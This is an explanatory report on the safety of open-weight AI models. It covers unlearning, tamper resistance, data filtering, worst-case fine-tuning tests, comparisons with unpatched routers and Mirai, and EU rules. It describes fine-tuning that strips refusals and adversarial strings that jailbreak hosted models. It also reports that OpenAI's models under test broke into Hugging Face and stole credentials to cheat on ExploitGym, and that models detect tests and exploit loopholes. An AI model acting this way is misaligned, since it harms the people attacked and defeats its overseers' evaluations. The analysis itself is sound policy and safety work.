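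Nobody knows what most of these people do with the models, because a model on someone's own computer doesn't send usage data to anyone. NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. It includes a claim by a person in a pro-ISIS chat room to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as security research, and police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The tool's author also objects to a handful of companies deciding what a model may output.

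### Unlearning

If refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, an obvious next step is to remove it. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model ignorant of a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. One technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever a harmful subject comes up, so that the model can't produce a useful answer.

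Unlearning may not survive further training, even if it looks successful when people only ask the model questions. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking on a model that had learned about dangerous biology, and it suppressed that knowledge about as well as never teaching it. But the protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology.

Other tests have had similar results. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite a case in which ten examples were enough, none of them related to biology, the subject the model was supposed to have forgotten. Those examples can't have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that unlearning obscures dangerous knowledge rather than removing it.

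Even if a method really erased the knowledge, a user could supply it in the prompt, and strong models are good at using information that is new to them.

### Training for tamper resistance

Another approach is for the developer to repeatedly simulate, during training, someone fine-tuning the model for harm, and to adjust the weights so that this fine-tuning is less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to both weapons-related knowledge and refusals, and reported that its method was the first to withstand the attacks tested.

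Outside researchers soon got worse results, first in a December 2024 evaluation by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues and then in a 2025 evaluation by Zora Che and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues summarise these evaluations as showing that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own experiments, partly for these reasons and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

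Defences across the field show the same gap between designers' results and those of outside testers. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, the best defences last for several hundred steps, each one round of adjustments to the weights. One likely reason is that designers train a model against a narrow range of attacks and then test it against similar ones, while a real attacker can vary the method until something works.

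Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, to deal with this problem. They ran many variations of nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use.

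At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, with harmfulness scores above 0.74. Five were versions of a Llama model with added defences, including the one by Tamirisa and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' designers had released, so the failures can't be attributed to errors in recreating the defences.

The scores measure how helpful an answer looks, not whether it would help someone cause harm. The 21 models were also fairly small, with no more than about eight billion weights each, although University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes them as leading models. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that the largest open-weight models take far more computing power and expertise to fine-tune. That limits who can make the first altered copy, but it does little to limit who can use that copy.

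Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting during pretraining, but they also think there may be a basic limit to how deeply later training can remove knowledge. They believe enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to avoid the problem by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on the full data and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

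The filter used a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. It flagged any training document that contained two or more of the terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the collection. A milder version used a second program, late in training, to check the flagged documents and keep those that seemed harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

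The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what a biological weapon would require but is not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the list of answers. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

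The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

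### How much protection does filtering give?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Casper and colleagues think an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Finding suitable training text may be the harder part. The biology documents came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

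A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Even together, they failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining many sources, which a model could do much faster than a person. Filtering might still help there if a model that knows no biology is also bad at searching for it. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, but Casper and colleagues know of no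 direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

Caution is also warranted because the models in the experiment were small and less capable than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge. A larger model might piece together a missing fact from documents that passed the filter. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says that Anthropic also used filtering to reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

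OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss-120b. The company filtered hazardous content out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about as capable in general but was trained without halving the biology data. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

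This result is better evidence about halving the number of relevant documents than about filtering in general, though Casper and colleagues treat it as a case of filtering that didn't work. The same facts usually appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them can still learn most of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their filter caught, which is a much stronger measure.

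Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may fail to recognise malicious requests. That could make casual misuse easier. It matters less once someone has removed the model's refusals, because the model would then comply even with requests it recognised as malicious.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, which they expected to work better than leaving the subject out. They had Claude rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another. The false documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess answers.

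Under some newer proposals, a developer could train certain knowledge and abilities into a removable part of the model and withhold that part at release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Other proposals would encrypt the weights or tie them to approved hardware, so that the model runs only with permission. Nobody has shown this to work for the most capable models, and a model that needs the developer's permission to run is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

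### Testing the worst case before release

If safeguards will probably fail, a developer can at least find out what the model could do without them before deciding whether to publish it. To do this, the developer has to remove the safeguards, train the model to be as dangerous as possible, and test its capabilities. Counting how often the finished model refuses harmful questions doesn't measure those capabilities.

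Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI altered the model to test what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made two altered versions, one for biology and one for hacking, and published neither. They easily reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

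They compared the biology version with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate the most someone could get out of a hosted model by tricking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

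| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than its competitors |
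| Outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Training it to hack barely improved its performance. In the most realistic hacking tests, which simulate a whole network, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints.

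According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public, and OpenAI published the weights.

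Wallace and colleagues trained only their own model, gpt-oss, for harmful tasks and tested the other three open-weight models as they were, so the comparison was stricter on gpt-oss. The others could probably have scored higher with the same training, which supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little. It also means that the study underestimates what a misuser could already do with the other three.

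### What a worst-case test can miss

A "worst-case" tampering test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the ability is absent, because someone else may succeed where the testers failed. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe such tests as giving an upper bound on what a misuser could extract. O'Brien and colleagues more accurately describe their own attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case.

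Wallace and colleagues list several ways their work may have fallen short. Their training data was limited, their model used fairly simple tools, and they did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it took advice from outside groups.

The study's biggest limit is that it shows only what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Later methods may get more out of the same weights. One reason to expect this is that most of the improvement the study found in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, and anyone could add a better browsing tool years after release.

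The baseline for comparison also changes with each release. If a new model is acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last one, a series of small increases can add up to a large increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and recommend judging a model's absolute abilities as well as what it adds to the risk from existing models.

Few developers seem to run such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. Developers may run tests they don't publish. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and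 holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it can reduce that risk enough.

A test is useful only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Z.AI says it gave selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Which harms can a developer leave out?

Filtering training data is suited to preventing harms that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Ordinary writing rarely includes the details of how to alter a virus, so a model trained without the specialist literature is unlikely to learn them.

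Filtering training data works poorly against offensive language or a willingness to help with crimes. Two other research groups filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one group's models to behave harmfully, the filtered models were not consistently more resistant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such behaviour needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any large body of text. Some exposure to harmful text may also help a model learn what to refuse.

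Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works better on a whole field of science than on a narrow topic within one. But filtering out a whole field also removes a lot of useful knowledge, which a developer might accept for a general chatbot but not for a model meant to help with vaccine research.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could train it on filtered data, then give approved researchers access to a separate library of the missing material. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage. But the developer of a published model has no way to reserve the library for people it trusts.

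Harmful uses of general skills are the hardest to prevent. In the Financial Times tests, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card information. A developer could remove examples of malicious programs from the training data, but a model that writes ordinary software well has already learned most of what it needs to write harmful software. Security staff also need many of the skills attackers use, so that they can find weaknesses first.

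OpenAI's hacking tests suggest there may be little to filter. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in them, so its refusal training offered no protection there. Its failures usually had ordinary causes, such as managing its time badly, misusing a tool or giving up too early on a good idea. Developers are working to correct these faults because they make a model worse at every long task. Each improvement will probably also make the next open-weight model better at hacking.

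## How far does the comparison between devices and models hold?

Unsupported routers and downloaded AI models are both hard to repair because other people hold the copies, but they differ in most of the factors that determine how much harm follows. Mirai's source code, which people have been copying since 2016, is a useful third case because nobody can recall it either, and botnet operators value it for the damage it can do.

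| | Router past end of support | Mirai's published source code | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Households and small firms, often unaware of any problem | Botnet operators, researchers, security companies | Businesses, researchers, hobbyists and some misusers |
| Does the holder want a fix? | Usually | No, because to an operator nothing is broken | Some do, depending on the fault |
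| Whom it harms | Mostly strangers, sometimes the owner | Owners of infected devices and targets of attacks | Strangers if someone misuses it, the holder if it makes mistakes |
| Fault or ability | Fault | Ability | Both |
| Can outsiders locate copies? | Often, from their network traffic | Not the files, but botnets built from them are visible | Mainly those on public sites and hosting services |
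| Does the stock shrink? | Yes, as devices break | No | No, though many users move to newer models |

### Who wants the fix?

The owner of an infected router has usually done nothing worse than buy a cheap product. Hardly anyone in the Dutch quarantine trials tried to keep the malware, and owners lost nothing they valued by removing it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that an ordinary software patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the earlier version could do. They give the example of someone who keeps the old version of an image generator to make nude art. This person may harm nobody, but the developer cannot distinguish them from someone who turns down the same update to make fake nude pictures of real people.

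Other users would want a fix. Suppose a company uses a downloaded model to answer customers' emails, and the model obeys instructions that outsiders have hidden in those emails (a weakness called prompt injection). The company is in much the same position as the owner of a vulnerable router, and it may fail to update for the same reasons. Seger and colleagues note that users of open-source software often don't know they are running an old version, or find that the new one doesn't work with their other programs.

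An update channel that reached every copy of a model would therefore protect the company with the email assistant, but the artist and the person making fake nudes would probably switch it off. Experience with devices is a good guide to faults that hurt the holder, but not to abilities that the holder uses against someone else.

### Faults and abilities

A good patch removes a vulnerability without affecting what the product does. A router, for example, works just as well after its maker removes a fixed password. No patch can do this when the product's useful function is itself dangerous. A model's knowledge of how viruses spread helps a vaccine researcher for the same reason that it might help someone planning an attack, so removing that knowledge makes the model worse for both.

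Even plain faults in a model are hard to remove completely. Seger and colleagues explain that developers often can't find the cause of a failure because they don't understand the inner workings of advanced models well. Some problems, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove entirely. Prompt injection is hard to stop because a model can't reliably distinguish a planted instruction from the text around it.

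How easily copies of a model can be found depends partly on where people run them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish between a user's own computer, a rented general-purpose server and a service that specialises in running models. The operator of a specialised service knows which models its customers use, so a developer could ask the operator to watch for misuse or stop offering a version. An infected router can be detected by the traffic it sends, but someone can use a model at home to plan a crime without sending any traffic.

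Weights don't wear out as routers do, but an old model may still become less dangerous in some fields because the world changes. If a model from 2024 can find only simple software flaws, it becomes less useful to attackers once programmers have used better models to find and fix those flaws. This is less true in biology, since a dangerous virus stays dangerous until someone develops a vaccine or treatment and people can get it.

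### Is published malware a closer match?

In several respects, a downloaded model is more like Mirai's code than like a router. Copies of both survive on private computers, people can alter them, and someone with little skill can use what a more skilled person made.

But open-weight models have many legitimate users, while Mirai's code has few besides researchers. Kapoor and colleagues mention health care and finance, where an organisation may be unable to send confidential records to an outside provider but can run a model on its own computers. Anyone who proposes restricting models has to weigh the loss of such uses, a concern that hardly arises with malware.

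Mirai can also infect only devices with known passwords or particular software flaws, so it would gradually run out of targets if manufacturers stopped selling such devices. A general-purpose model has many uses, so no single improvement elsewhere would make it harmless.

Another difference is that Mirai's code was almost ready to run, while a model usually supplies only part of what an attacker needs. The user still has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the plan. Mirai's role in the attack on Dyn is clear, but people often dispute whether a model contributed to an attack.

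Metasploit, a free tool for testing whether a computer system can be broken into, may be a better comparison than Mirai. Security staff use it on their own networks, but criminals can use it on other people's, and its publishers can't restrict it to the security staff. Kapoor and colleagues list it among the tools that could already help attackers look for vulnerabilities before language models existed. The security field has lived with such tools for many years, which is mildly encouraging about models that help with hacking. That experience is not evidence about models that help with biology, where Metasploit has no counterpart.

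### When does publication help defenders?

Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing potentially dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

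Publishing a flaw in ordinary software generally does little harm, because attackers can often find the flaw for themselves, a patch usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

Unsupported routers have neither a patch nor a way to deliver one. Open-weight models have similar problems, since fixes are partial and many people who hold copies won't install them. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication would probably favour attackers more as AI models grew more capable. Seger and colleagues agree but call the conclusion tentative, because the balance between attackers and defenders varies with the model, its use and what the developer publishes.

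The two cases are also connected, because open-weight models can be used to find flaws in devices. A model that is good at finding firmware flaws can help a router company fix the products it still supports. If the same model finds a flaw in a router past end of support, the owner can replace the router, but nobody will write a patch. The more old equipment remains in use, the less defenders gain from a model that attackers can also download.

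### The case for publishing weights

A hospital may depend on a supplier to update its scanner, but someone who has downloaded a model can test and fine-tune it without the developer's help, or hire anyone they like to do so. They can do this, and keep using the model, even after the developer has lost interest or closed.

Users of hosted models depend on the provider for all of this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that providers regularly retire old models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments that used them. Safeguards on hosted models can also get in the way of legitimate research. For example, researchers simulating human behaviour in a 2022 study needed a model that would produce toxic speech, as some people do, and most hosted models would have suppressed it.

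A provider or a government can also cut off people's access to a model. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published in June 2026, argued that recent restrictions by the US government and Anthropic had alarmed many businesses and countries, which were now looking for AI "that no one else can terminate". To them, it is a benefit that nobody can recall a published model.

The argument became political in July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland describe industry fears that the US government would respond with a ban, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter. The copy on NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and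 Hugging Face. PPC Land soon reported 77. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 organisations, including Google and OpenAI.

Much of the letter concerns competition and American leadership, but it also makes a security case. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They expect many independent teams to find and fix more weaknesses than one company could. They also point out that hosted models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

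Many of the signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that open-weight models could encourage more people to adopt AI and so raise chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. The arguments may still be right, but the letter includes no measurements to support them.

The claim about finding and fixing weaknesses relies on the history of open-source software, but open-weight models are less like that software than the signatories suggest. A programmer can find the mistaken line in source code and submit a correction, but a model's weights contain no such line to correct. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research, such as tracing the source of a bias, also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish.

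A model's flaws also spread to whatever people build on it, much as the flaws in Realtek's kit spread to many brands of router. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-weight models may reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same product, because users adapt them in different ways. They compare that danger to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected a huge number of computers because so many used processors designed by Intel and ARM.

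One study supports both sides. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to generate strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on hosted models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of publication, since one developer's release exposed weaknesses in other companies' products. But those companies also learned of a weakness they could act on, which the signatories say is the purpose of openness.

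### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

The most concrete evidence that defenders need open-weight models comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents broke in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a record of more than 17,000 events.

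The company's staff wanted to use a language model to work through this record. They tried hosted models first, but the record was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own computers. They say this let them do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, none of the stolen credentials in the record had to leave the company.

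This is one incident, and the victim's business is sharing open models. But OpenAI confirms part of the account, saying that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

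A provider could meet some of the need by relaxing its safeguards for defenders it has vetted. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations early use of the company's hacking-related models without giving them the weights, according to The Next Web. Joining such a scheme might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have kept the credentials on Hugging Face's own computers. A small company attacked at the weekend may also have no time to apply.

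When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know what had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which it was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI says the models broke in to look for information that would help them cheat. The programmer antirez sees the incident as a preview of the first serious AI accident, which he expects inside a leading laboratory. He considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks from AI.

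The attack shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is to publish them. OpenAI was running the models itself and could stop running them. If a published model had the same abilities, no company could stop everyone else from running it.

### What does a model add to the harm people can already do?

Criminals wrote convincing scam emails long before language models existed, so the fact that a model can write one tells us little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could do without them. Their test has six steps:

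1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Open-weight models can be compared with web search, older software or hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues insist that any comparison with hosted models account for the fact that people sometimes get past those models' safeguards.

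They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be correct, but they could not show on their own that open-weight models had made matters worse.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two kinds of harm themselves, one of which was fake sexual images of real people. Such images had existed for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000. But people could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a chosen person, and someone with no expertise could then use the fine-tuned model, often on an ordinary laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable and the defences weak.

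Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low in their other case, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model.

That second judgement dates from February 2024 and needs to be reassessed. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were using previously unknown flaws to break into another company's servers. Those models were not open-weight, so the attack doesn't prove that the judgement was wrong about open-weight models. But Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much harder to take for granted now.

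Most of the ideas in Mirai's code were old by September 2016, but publishing it made botnets easier to build, and dozens of groups were soon running their own versions. Someone who considered only whether the code revealed anything new might have missed that danger. Similarly, Photoshop could already produce the fake images, but AI models let people make them with little effort or skill.

Kapoor and colleagues say their test alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits, include what the public loses when a developer holds a model back, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

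It also gives an answer for one moment, while a published model may be in use for years. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm the model may cause after people fine-tune it further. It adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of hosted ones. Present evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of the overall risk, whether high or low.

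### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own position on the company's website three days later. Shepard and Eastland report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Amodei denied the accusation and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

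He agrees with several of the letter's points. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and accepts that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also thinks it would be pointless to ban American businesses from using Chinese models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public.

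His objection to publication, second on his list, is that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that open-weight ones may be riskier because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can monitor their use and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He rejects the letter's suggestion that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the reverse is at least as likely.

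Amodei gives an example from biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials, and that defending against it would take years even if the effort went as well as the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. The letter's argument about defenders is weakest here, because giving everybody the same model doesn't help much when defenders need so much longer to act than attackers. However, Amodei cites no measurement to support his worry.

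He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm to appear may be tolerable with a hosted model, because the provider can then step in. But if the weights have been published, people will go on using the harmful version after the harm has been demonstrated.

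Seger and colleagues had argued three years earlier that open release is irreversible, with no "undo" function. They thought that the models of 2023 probably could not enable the most extreme harms, and that publishing software and most AI models had done more good than harm. They expected this to change for some forthcoming models, and recommended that developers not publish those, "at least initially".

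They were partly concerned about cost. Training the largest Llama 2 model cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but someone who had downloaded it could run it on rented hardware for about $4 an hour. Some misuse needs only a few good answers, so a person who could never have built the model can still afford to misuse it. The price of that hardware tends to fall and fine-tuning methods improve, while the published weights stay available.

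### Disagreements about facts

Evidence could in principle settle several of the disputes. One is whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models, and the answer probably differs by field. In hacking, researchers could give both sides the same model and measure how quickly attackers find flaws and defenders repair them. A fair test would have to include equipment that gets no repairs. In biology, the attackers' half of the experiment is too dangerous to run, so the evidence will always be more indirect.

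Another question is whether holding a model back achieves anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a saying among supporters of open weights that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They believe that malicious people will get open-weight models even if the law forbids it. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer achieves little by withholding its own.

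Falling training costs also limit what developers can achieve by withholding a model. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Withholding a model therefore delays others' access to similar capabilities, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

Amodei's proposal also depends on whether tests can find a dangerous ability before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that reliable testing has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Amodei admits that testing would have to be worldwide to work, and so would need the Chinese government's agreement.

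### How much weight should an irreversible error carry?

People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether to publish. Suppose they put the chance that a certain model will prove seriously harmful at 5%, and expect the harm to become obvious after a year. If the model is hosted, the provider can withdraw it then, and the public suffers one year of harm. If it is published and remains useful to criminals for ten years, the public may suffer ten. The chance of error is the same in both cases, but the expected harm is ten times as great. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

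A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish has reason to wait, because it can release the weights later but can't recall them once they are published. Seger and colleagues say that some models may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* likewise proposes releasing models in tiers and deferring those that developers can't yet release safely.

But delaying publication causes harms that may also be hard to reverse. A defender may be attacked while still waiting for a capable model. If a few companies come to control the AI that everyone else depends on, publishing weights later may not undo that control. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a hosted model alone decides what the model may do, and that publishing the weights distributes this power. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse could accept the illustrative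 figures above and still choose publication.

The evidence also doesn't establish who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories would leave open-weight models alone until someone demonstrates harm, while Amodei would make developers of capable models pass tests first. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. For most products, a government can reduce this difficulty by acting late and ordering a recall. Published weights can't be recalled, so the government has to decide how much risk to accept while the evidence is still poor.

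## What do current rules demand of products that cannot be fixed later?

Governments can regulate devices more easily than AI models because they can order manufacturers to keep repairing what they sell. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires this for most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

### Europe's duty to keep writing fixes

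Under the Act, a maker must deal with a product's vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use it. This support period must be at least five years, unless the product will go out of use sooner. A refrigerator likely to be used for 20 years should therefore get 20 years of fixes. But the maker sets the period and may consider what its competitors offer, so companies that all choose short periods could cite one another to justify them. The European Commission can respond by setting a longer minimum for a whole product category.

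Where automatic updates suit the product, the maker must turn them on by default and let the owner postpone them or opt out. Security fixes must normally be free, and each must stay available for at least ten years, so someone who starts using an old router again can still install its last fixes.

Manufacturers must also keep a machine-readable list of each product's software components. Such a list would have helped with the Ripple20 flaws, which were in Treck's networking code. But manufacturers only have to list the top-level components, and Treck's code was often inside a part they had bought from someone else.

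A software company is allowed to fix only the latest version of a product if users of older versions can upgrade without paying for the new version or for new hardware. Microsoft would have had trouble using this rule to stop fixing Windows 10, since millions of working computers didn't meet the requirements of Windows 11.

The Act does little about manufacturers that shut down. They have to warn the authorities and, as far as they can, their customers, but they don't have to give their source code to anyone who could continue the repairs. The owner of Schneier's hypothetical door lock would therefore get a warning but no fix. The Act also exempts medical devices and motor vehicles, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, so hospital scanners and cars, two of the products that people keep longest, depend on other laws.

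### What happens to products already sold?

Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act unless they are substantially modified after that date. However, the duty to report exploited flaws, which began on 11 September 2026, covers these older products too. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting website, which the EU's cybersecurity agency runs.

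The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's guidance, the reporting duty continues after support ends but the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. Suppose a router company learns that criminals are exploiting a model it stopped supporting in 2016. It has to tell the authorities and warn the owners, but it doesn't have to write a patch. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, so the report is never due if no such measure appears.

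Warnings could still persuade some owners to replace their routers. But a maker often has no way to contact the people who bought its products, as research on Mirai found. The Act allows national response teams to warn users when the maker is slow to do so, although these teams may not know who the owners are either.

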